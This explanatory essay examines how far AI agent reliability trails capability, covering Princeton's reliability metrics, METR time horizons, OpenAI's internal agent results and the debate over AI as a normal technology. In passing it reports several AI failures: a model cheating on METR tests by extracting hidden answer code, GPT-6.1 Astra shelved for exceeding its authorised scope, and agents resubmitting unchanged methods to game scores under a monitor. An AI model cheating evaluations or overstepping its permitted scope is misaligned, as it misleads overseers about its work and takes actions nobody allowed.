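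The methods also changed during those 11 years. Google began three years before AlexNet, when computers were much worse at recognising objects in images, so it spent part of that time waiting for a better invention, as happened with the transistor and the integrated circuit. Patel suggested that current AI models already have the general perception and common sense that self-driving engineers had to build, so putting a model to work in a new field would be more like taking a working car to a new city. Karpathy doubted that the models had come that far. If Patel were right, deployment would be much faster, as Waymo's expansion illustrates. The company took 11 years to open in its first city and two more to open in its second, but in September 2026 it opened in three at once.

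## How far reliability trails capability in AI agents

Waymo's record gives a crash rate per mile of ordinary service, but the evidence on AI agents comes mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers can repeat. Some researchers run an agent on the same task several times to see how consistent its results are. Others measure how much shorter a task must be for a model to complete it 80% of the time instead of 50%. Reliability trails capability on both measures, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers calculate it.

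### Five runs of the same task

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a paper by a Princeton University group, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent changes bookings and pays refunds. The group used only 26 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors, such as mistakes in the answer key.

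Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of the data. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. They calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

- Consistency: whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and cost about the same.
- Robustness: whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, formats change or someone rewords the request.
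- Predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety: how often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm that could do.

If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency for that task is

(2p − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of the results, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that always succeeds scores 1. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because the metric measures steadiness separately from accuracy.

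Two agents with 60% accuracy can therefore have very different scores. One might solve the same 60% of tasks every time and fail the rest, so users could learn what it was good for. Its score would be 1. The other might have a 60% chance of solving each task, for a score of 0.04. It would solve 99% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 8% of them all five times.

The group's preprint calculated this metric incorrectly. It used the formula for estimating a population's variance from a sample, which for five runs gives 1.25 times p(1 − p). It then divided this by p(1 − p) and subtracted the result from 1, so every task with mixed results scored 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the software raised to 0. Four people independently pointed out the mistake, and the published paper corrects it.

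| Successes in five runs | Preprint score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.04 |

Under the old metric, one failure in five runs counted as heavily as a near-even split between successes and failures. The new metric gives slightly high scores when there are only five runs. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0, but it will average 0.2 because some of its results will look consistent by luck.

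Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes steady behaviour easier than GAIA's open web does. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. The newest models as a group made small gains on τ-bench. The study does not include models as recent as GPT-6 Astra.

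Some components of reliability improved much more than others. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that when they report 80% confidence, they are right closer to 80% of the time. They have not become consistently better at discrimination, or giving higher confidence to the tasks they get right than to those they get wrong. Rewording a request still changes the results of many models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

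### What the average hides

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. It excludes safety because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would get a safety score near 1, which would raise its average.

The average hides other things too. The table compares the lowest-ranked and top-ranked agents on Princeton's leaderboard.

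| Measure | Lowest-ranked agent | Top-ranked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17% | 75% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| of which outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The weaker agent has almost the same outcome consistency as the stronger one, largely because it keeps failing the same tasks. The two are also similarly robust. Predictability accounts for about three-quarters of the difference in their overall reliability.

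Predictability partly measures accuracy, even though the researchers wanted to separate the two. The score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence (from 0 to 1) and the result (0 for failure, 1 for success). An agent that claims complete confidence on every task therefore gets a score equal to its accuracy. The most accurate agent on the leaderboard solves 80% of tasks and has a predictability score of 0.81. It would have scored 0.84 by reporting 80% confidence every time. Its discrimination score is 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, so it can barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones. It still ranks third overall, and a buyer who looked only at the overall score would miss this weakness.

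High robustness scores may also be partly due to an easy test. According to the paper, simulated faults affect 20% of tool calls, but the software then retries up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success. Only about 2% of calls leave the agent with a failure to handle.

The scale of the score may exaggerate how far reliability trails accuracy. The top agent is 58 percentage points more accurate than the bottom one but only 18 points more reliable. However, the bottom agent is only 31 points short of perfect reliability, compared with 83 points short of perfect accuracy. As a share of that room for improvement, the top agent's lead is 70% in accuracy and 58% in reliability, a much smaller difference. This comparison is between agents, so it doesn't show how fast either measure rose over time.

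In *New Paper*, an essay on the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that they might be wrong about slow progress. They calculate that agents would reach 100% reliability in three years if the trend continued in a straight line. They don't expect that, because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be as hard as the last, much as Karpathy does for self-driving. They also answer the objection that reliability will stop mattering once agents are accurate enough. For high-stakes autonomous work, they think that would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. Their own tests could not confirm even the lowest of these levels, because showing 99.9% success with 90% confidence takes about 2,300 runs without a failure, and five runs of 191 tasks make only 955.

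### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, produced the task-length measurements mentioned earlier. It runs a model six times on each software task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the task's length, measured as the time a skilled person needs. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which that chance is 80%.

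At its 50% horizon, a model succeeds about half the time across tasks, but its chance on any one task may be far from even. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its unreliability therefore came from differences between tasks, and someone who knew which tasks it could do would find it far more dependable than a 50% success rate suggests.

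The 50% and 80% horizons give a rough estimate of how long reliability takes to catch up with capability. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts its 50% horizon at about three hours. In spring 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours. If its 80% horizon was between a sixth and a quarter of that, as in METR's earlier results, it was between 2.7 and 4 hours. On that assumption, models reached three hours at 80% success roughly eight months after they reached it at 50%.

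METR changed its tests during those eight months. In January 2026 it introduced a revised set of tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before (METR, 2026). In March it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. METR's explanation of GPT-5's results still gives a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, while Lee gives three hours.

The uncertainty in the longest horizons is much larger. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes to find where its success rate falls to 50%, and the best models now complete some of the hardest tasks. Lee reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress, nearly twice the estimated lag. METR now warns that any value above 16 hours is unreliable.

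Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that the tasks are still hard enough to test models at 80% success, and harder still at 95%. He argues that a graph of 50% success does not measure reliable performance at all, and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. If 1 task in 100 is impossible because of an error in the task, even a perfect model can't get above 99%.

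In November METR published a broader set of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The measurements include longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

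### How long each nine might take

Toby Ord's constant-failure model, described earlier, predicts the horizons that METR can't measure. An agent's horizon for a success rate p, compared with its 50% horizon, is

T(p)/T(50%) = ln(p)/ln(0.5)

For 99% success this ratio is 0.0145, or about 1/69, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of 14 minutes. Raising the 99% horizon to 16 hours would take 6.1 doublings. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* assumed a doubling every seven months, which makes the wait about four years. At the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America gives, the wait is about two years. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes log₂(10) = 3.3 more doublings, or about 13 months at the four-month rate.

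Measured 80% horizons are shorter than this model predicts. The model puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon was 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes. Ord thought this difference was within the margin of error, but the lowest ratio in METR's range is one-sixth, which is further from a third.

Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026 after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, explains that the new curve has a second parameter, k, which is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if it falls as the task goes on. Every model had a k below 1, and most were near 0.6. The formula becomes

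T(p)/T(50%) = [ln(p)/ln(0.5)]^(1/k)

The table gives the delay behind the 50% horizon if all horizons double every four months.

| Success rate | Horizon, constant rate | Delay | Horizon, k = 0.6 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 of the 50% horizon | 7 months | 1/7 | 11 months |
| 90% | 1/7 | 11 months | 1/23 | 18 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 24 months | 1/1,160 | 41 months |
| 99.9% | 1/690 | 38 months | 1/54,000 | 63 months |

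The eight-month lag estimated from GPT-5 and Claude Mythos Preview falls between the two predictions for 80% reliability. At 99% reliability, the predictions are 17 months apart. With k at 0.6, each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes 22 months instead of 13.

The uncertainty is even wider than this range. METR's curve and Hamilton's fit the data about equally well, but Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. Ord slightly prefers Hamilton's curve and calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

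The formula can fail badly at the extremes, as it does when applied to people. Ord reports that METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, with a k of about 0.37. From those figures, the formula gives them a 99% horizon of less than a tenth of a second. People can plainly work reliably for longer than that, so a curve that fits success rates around 50% may be useless near 99%.

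The assumption of steady doubling has its own problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but do get harder beyond that. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The 14-minute horizon calculated above falls within the 2-to-30-minute range, where a tiny change in a model's success rate could move its 99% horizon a long way. The two-year delay is therefore best treated as a worked example of what one simple model implies.

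### Agents at work inside OpenAI

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often agents finished OpenAI staff's research tasks without help. These tasks are closer to ordinary use than benchmark tasks are.

| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents completed a larger share of the longer tasks in October than of the shorter ones in March. At those success rates, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. But they still failed on more than half of the tasks that take two to four hours, while leading models had a 50% horizon of 16 hours on METR's benchmark by May.

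These figures also suggest that the failure rate isn't constant. If it were, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, so 46% on the shorter tasks would imply about 21% on the longer ones, but the agents achieved 35%. However, researchers may have given them only the long tasks that looked suitable, which would produce the same pattern.

Progress may have been slower at higher success rates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. If he is right, the agents' ability to finish tasks some of the time improved much faster than their ability to finish them dependably. But four months is a short period, and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*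 (2026), says OpenAI warned that staff may have changed the mix of tasks they gave to agents as the models improved.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

A model can become better at its tasks and still be too unreliable to release. In September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped its planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

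This kind of failure doesn't show up in a time horizon, because an agent may complete a task by doing something it wasn't allowed to do. In the Princeton scheme, such a failure would lower the safety score, which the overall average leaves out. OpenAI's decision resembles MIT's practice of returning an entire lot of Apollo gates because of a few faults that screening could not remove. Testers can't screen out the bad cases if they can't find every situation in which a model oversteps its limits.

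The decision is good evidence that reliability can determine a release date, but it doesn't show how long such delays usually last. By November, OpenAI's researchers were discussing a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the same Russian report.

### Why none of these is a failure rate in service

A failure rate requires a definition of failure, a known mix of demands and stated operating conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* acknowledges that all three are poorly defined for AI agents and offers its metrics as a first step towards measuring reliability in the classical sense.

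When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, METR had trouble defining failure because the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. An automatic test that the model had fooled would record a success, even though a user who needs a working program would count the cheat as a failure.

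The mix of tasks can change an agent's success rate as much as the choice of model does. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. At those rates, they would succeed 74% of the time for a team whose work was nine-tenths monitoring and one-tenth coding, and 30% of the time if the proportions were reversed.

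Test conditions are also easier than those at work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR itself has pointed out. In METR's tests, a computer can score every task, no other agents get in the way, resources are rarely scarce and few tasks carry a penalty for mistakes. The tasks are also self-contained, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with existing code. But a person at work can correct an agent halfway through a task, which these tests don't allow.

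OpenAI's figures come from real work, but they are estimates for one company's researchers, who choose what to delegate. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct. A company that counted only the failures its staff noticed would therefore underestimate its failure rate.

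An organisation that uses an agent for one fairly stable job could measure its failure rate directly. An airline, for example, could define what counts as a failed conversation, then have experts check 1,000 completed conversations chosen at random. If they found no failures, the airline could be 90% confident that the agent failed in fewer than 0.23% of conversations, as long as the customers, the airline's rules and the model stayed the same.

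## Whether the historical lags carry over to AI

The transistor took 10 to 12 years to become dependable, while factory boilers took more than a century. These lags are informative about AI only if their causes also apply to AI, and forecasters disagree about whether they do. Some expect AI to meet the same obstacles as electricity and self-driving cars. Others expect it to avoid most of them, partly because AI systems may soon do much of the work of improving AI.

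### The case for a long lag

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the Princeton researchers who measured agent reliability, set out the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the economy over decades and that people can keep control of it. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also call electricity and the internet normal.

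"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates invention, meaning the development of new AI methods such as large language models, from innovation, which turns those methods into products. People and firms then adopt the products, and their use spreads through the economy. Each stage has its own factors that limit its speed. Slides that Narayanan prepared for the World Bank list the gap between capability and reliability as one of these factors, along with safety, learning curves, and changes to organisations and laws.

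Narayanan and Kapoor expect long delays where mistakes can do serious harm. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes and disputes their account of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these systems used statistical methods that were decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, because testers struggle to anticipate every condition under which a complex model will operate. One tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

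Self-driving cars are another of their examples. Better software let the cars drive in harder conditions, which produced better data and then better software. But each round could be only a little more ambitious than the last, because a mistake could kill someone, and the process took over two decades. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in hours because losing a game harmed no one.

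Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that many of the limits on AI lie outside the AI system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan gives the example of new medical treatments, which often need 10 to 15 years of trials with thousands of people. He still considers the framework correct, barring a break with the past such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. He also cites the Princeton results, in which reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points over about 24 months. He thinks that, for now, an agent can be any two of general-purpose, fully automated and suitable for high-stakes work, but not all three.

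Much of this argument concerns diffusion rather than reliability. Narayanan expects firms to take decades to reorganise around AI, as factories took about 40 years to do so with electric motors. But the motors were dependable long before the factories changed. If AI follows the same path, it could become reliable within ten years and still take decades to transform the economy. The sepsis tool and the self-driving car are better evidence about reliability, though in both cases an error can seriously harm someone before anyone corrects it.

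### The case for a short lag

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects recursive self-improvement to begin within 2 to 10 years and to produce models that overcome most of these limits. It also argues that AI is already spreading too fast to fit the normal-technology account, because the boldest users, rather than the most careful, determine how fast it spreads. It cites one study in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and another in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, which they did without waiting for a hospital to buy a system and train them.

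People quickly take up an unreliable tool when they can check its answers, so quick adoption doesn't show that the tool will soon be dependable. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to look for problems in a treatment plan can ignore a bad answer, but a hospital that relies on an automatic alarm to find patients with sepsis may not notice the ones it misses. The doctors' enthusiasm is therefore compatible with the sepsis tool's failure.

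The two sides also measure AI's spread differently, though settling this dispute would tell us little about reliability. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but note that this use took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since an official could take a tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, his remarks to a historians' roundtable in November, Vinsel (2026) still found the adoption of generative AI so normal that it was boring.

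The argument about learning is more relevant. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some of them passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. AI took far longer, probably because it learned less from each hour of experience, and future AI may learn more. This is a good reply to the claim that each round of learning must be slow, but it applies only to removing faults. Passing a driving test doesn't show that a teenager will cause fewer than one death per 100 million miles. States license teenagers anyway because they know from long experience how teenagers drive. A new AI model has no such record, and faster learning would not reduce the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a driverless car would need to demonstrate its safety.

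AI developers also have an advantage that transistor makers lacked. Some of Bell Labs' early transistors were excellent, but nobody could make identical copies of them. A developer can copy a model exactly at almost no cost. A developer can also send a correction to every user at once, whereas the Air Force could improve a transistor inside a missile only by replacing it.

But every copy of a model has the same faults, and a bad update also reaches everyone. The AI Futures Project describes how the social network X released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and abused people for hours. By contrast, a bad lot of Apollo gates contained at most 5,000, and MIT could send it back.

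AI might still need a new invention, as the transistor needed the integrated circuit. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that even this would cause little delay. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and a new method could use today's computing power from the start. The essay estimates the wait for the invention with a rule of thumb called Lindy's law. If s years have passed since the last comparable advance, the chance of another within t years is

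t/(s + t)

Nine years after the transformer, this gives a 25% chance within the next three years and a 50% chance within the next nine. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a program that has never failed has the same form, and it relies just as heavily on the assumption that we know nothing else about the case.

The argument about computing power is plausible for capability but weaker for reliability. Manufacturers had experience with other integrated circuits but still had to deal with drifting sodium in MOS transistors. A new kind of AI could similarly start with enormous computing power and no record of how it fails.

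### AI as its own reliability engineer

Engineers had to diagnose and correct the faults in transistors, but AI may be able to do some of that work on its own faults. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in an experiment at Anthropic in August 2026, described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the job of correcting ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, making claims that a source doesn't support, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

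For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly:

1. read a survey of earlier research and the results that the other agents had posted;
2. chose a training method and wrote a short paper describing it;
3. submitted its code to a monitor, which rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers;
4. trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor;
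5. sent the result to a separate program for scoring.

The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score)/(1 − old score)

If a model behaved well 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the method closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five tests, so a method that left any one test unimproved scored zero overall.

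For all ten failures, the top method also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop each one. On all seven, the agents found a better method than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting from a human idea did not help the agents.

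This comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so owed something to luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, not counting the processors used for training, so five agents running for 48 hours would cost $960. A researcher at the study's rate of $150 an hour would cost $1,200 for one eight-hour day.

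The improvements were also modest by the standards of reliability engineering. In the sycophancy runs that tested parts of the set-up, the complete version closed 23% to 29% of the gap. If the scores correspond roughly to shares of failures, that improvement is about an eighth of a nine.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying more than 50 ways to correct a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best raised the early version's score on an automated audit of the ten failures to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. Chen and colleagues caution that the result covers only those ten failures, and they didn't check whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

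The researchers caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents produced. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

The experiment's main limitation is that somebody had already identified all ten failures and written tests for them. Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare failures may have no test, and that harder ones may appear only when an agent works for days. A short test on fixed questions would miss these slower failures, much as a short run of an Apollo gate missed slow corrosion. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry that systematic errors could escape both people and AI, leaving developers falsely confident that a model is safe. If a test has such an error,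 an automated researcher will only get faster at producing models that pass the flawed test.

Similar problems arise in ordinary computing. In *A World Model for Operations*, Beckett (2026), an engineer who keeps large computer systems running, argues that AI became good at coding because a machine can easily check code a million times. People usually discover faults in running systems through incidents, so there is no comparable signal to train on.

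Forecasts of how far AI will take over its own development vary widely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff copying short pieces of code from chatbots in 2023–25, and agents editing whole files by 2025–26. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, thought a model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, most likely below the frontier at first. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* also predicts that models will become central to AI development, but with more waste and repetition as developers add agents, so that progress is closer to linear than exponential.

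Narayanan points out that a claim to have automated AI research could mean anything from automatically searching through small design changes to replacing the entire research community. His group tests the harder kind by giving agents research problems whose human solutions are not yet public, so that the people who solved them can judge the agents' work. In August 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on two such case studies. The evidence so far therefore suggests that AI can quickly and cheaply fix faults that people can already measure, but gives much less support to the idea that it can discover unknown ones.

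### Comparing AI with the transistor

Apollo's logic gate had a fixed specification, so engineers could agree on what counted as a failure and combine the evidence from 200,000 gates. People ask a general-purpose agent for almost anything, may disagree about whether it succeeded, and give it harder jobs as it improves. These differences suggest a longer lag than the transistor's. But a company can narrow the job. An agent that only changes airline bookings has something close to a specification and could become dependable years before a general assistant.

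Engineers also came to understand the physics of transistor failures. AI developers can inspect every number in a model, but they usually can't use those numbers to explain why it gave a wrong answer.

This difference is smaller than it looks, because transistor engineers did not start with that understanding. They stabilised MOS transistors with phosphorus, for example, before they agreed on what was wrong. Training a model until it behaves better is a similar remedy. Such remedies can work, but engineers who don't know why one works will find it hard to predict when it will stop working.

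Manufacturers could use heat to compress years of ageing into weeks, and they could calculate the speed-up with the Arrhenius relation. AI developers have no equivalent. They can run 10,000 copies of an agent at once, but this doesn't make any trial longer. If a fault appears only on the third day of a job, 10,000 one-hour trials will all miss it. Running 10,000 three-day trials in parallel could reveal it and would take three days, far less than waiting a year for corrosion. AI therefore has the advantage for faults that testers know how to provoke. Parallel trials are much less useful if they all leave out the same real-world condition, as the sepsis tool's internal tests may have done.

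The buyers differ too. The Air Force paid heavily for manufacturing records and failure analysis, and gave engineers time to use them. AI companies sell to hundreds of millions of people who mostly want a quick, useful answer. These sales provide far more money and experience than Minuteman did, but put little pressure on the companies to measure failure rates. Early transistor makers also sold to tolerant customers, such as hearing-aid wearers, and the evidence of reliability came later, when other buyers demanded it. Hospitals, airlines and banks could bring about the same change in AI if they insist on such evidence before they buy.

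### Years, effort or operating exposure

Comparing lags in years assumes that a year of AI development contains about as much relevant work and use as a year in the 1950s did. It almost certainly contains much more of both, so measuring the lags by effort or operating exposure would produce much shorter forecasts.

A rough estimate from 2026, obtained largely from an AI model, is that people spent 15,000 to 30,000 person-years on steam-engine safety between about 1700 and 1900. An agent that never stops works 8,760 hours a year, more than four times as long as a full-time employee. If their work were as good as people's, 10,000 agents could do that much work in four to eight months.

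But operators who didn't read the Franklin Institute's findings, and a Congress slow to require a proper test, delayed safe boilers more than a lack of labour did. Thousands of extra engineers would not necessarily have made either act sooner.

Operating exposure is a better measure, since Duane's rule relates reliability to hours of use. AI accumulates exposure quickly. The AI Futures Project puts ChatGPT's traffic at a few hundred million conversations a day. At 300 million a day, eight days without a failure would be enough to show, with 90% confidence, that the failure rate is below one per billion conversations.

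The calculation assumes that somebody notices every failure, but users who believe a wrong answer won't report it. It also assumes that the model stays the same for those eight days and that the conversations resemble its future work, but a billion short chats provide little evidence of how an agent will behave when it works alone for a week.

AI labour can shorten diagnosis and repair more than any other stage. In the earlier example, a part failed a year into its test and took six months to repair, so the proof took 4.1 years in total. If AI cut the repair to a day, the proof would still take 3.6 years.

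The same arithmetic applies to software engineering. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was about a third of the work before coding agents arrived. Making that third ten times faster saves 30% of the total time, and making it instantaneous saves only 33%.

Besides speeding up repairs, AI might build better simulations to replace some real-world exposure, or check millions of past conversations for failures that users missed. But it can't make a fault that takes a month to appear show up sooner. Regulators' schedules may be more flexible, since the AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to help laboratories persuade officials to cut red tape, though nobody has yet been able to test that prediction.

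### Observations that would favour each side

Most of these disagreements have consequences that people could check before anyone builds a superintelligence.

| Disagreement | Would favour a long lag | Would favour a short lag |
|---|---|---|
| Whether careful institutions or bold users set the pace | Hospitals still require human checks many years after their staff began using AI | Hospitals soon let AI work alone, and their published failure rates stay low |
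| Whether learning from real use must be slow | Agents need years of service in each new job | Agents reach a known, low failure rate in a new job within weeks |
| Whether AI can find its own faults | Test scores improve, but incidents in service stay as common as before | Automated researchers find faults that nobody had tests for, and their fixes reduce incidents |
| Whether self-improvement removes outside limits | Models train their successors, but failure rates in service fall no faster | Failure rates fall much faster once models train their successors |
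| Whether a new AI method would be reliable early | It brings new kinds of failure that take years to remove | It matches older models' reliability soon after release |

Nearly every row depends on failure rates in real use, which companies rarely publish. User counts, public test scores and the share of code that AI writes are easier to find, but none of them can settle these questions.

### Harm before reliability

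Companies can use AI before it becomes reliable, so a long lag may not give people time to adapt before AI does anything important. Steamboat explosions, for example, became more frequent as traffic grew, even though the rate per mile fell. If the use of AI doubled every year while its failure rate halved every two years, the number of failures would rise by 41% a year, or 32-fold in ten years.

Narayanan describes companies that rushed to automate their work and then discovered the problems, including legal liability when an agent deletes important data. He thinks an agent can't yet be general-purpose, automated and suitable for high-stakes work all at once, but companies may still try to combine the three.

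Attackers need even less reliability. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A tool that works 5% of the time would be useless to an accountant, but it could be enough for a criminal who wants to break into any one of a hundred hospitals, because it has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. An honest user who needs to complete 100 jobs without a failure has only a 0.6% chance of doing so, even with a tool that works 95% of the time.

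In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to affect jobs slowly, but they don't dismiss misuse on the same grounds, because they accept that attackers can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. They think publicly available models trail the most capable ones by a few months at most, so restricting access would delay attackers only briefly. They would rather invest in resilience, for example by finding and repairing weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids.

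Kapoor and Narayanan's precedent is the early internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites and worms caused billions of dollars in damage. Companies eventually improved their software, automated their testing and got better at releasing fixes. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers had the advantage for a time and that AI could help them regain it. Resilience may work in the end, but people can suffer a great deal of harm first.

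Defenders can use unreliable tools as well. A program that finds a real weakness in 5% of its attempts is useful to a software company that can quickly discard the false alarms. Companies have long used automated tools to find weaknesses, and they have better access to their own systems than outsiders do. But they must also repair each weakness without breaking anything else, which requires more reliability than finding it. An attacker can study a repair as soon as it is released, while a hospital with a small technical staff may take months to install it.

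Attackers have less of an advantage when each attempt is risky or takes a lot of resources. A failed break-in may alert the target. A biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill, so an attacker can't try a hundred times. The danger is therefore greatest for attacks that a criminal can repeat from a distance with few resources.

Records of successful attacks could show how well defenders are coping. If attacks on hospitals rose after the release of a capable public model and then fell within months, the case for resilience would be much stronger. If they kept rising while AI remained too unreliable to help hospitals defend themselves, a longer reliability lag would leave hospitals exposed to harm for longer.
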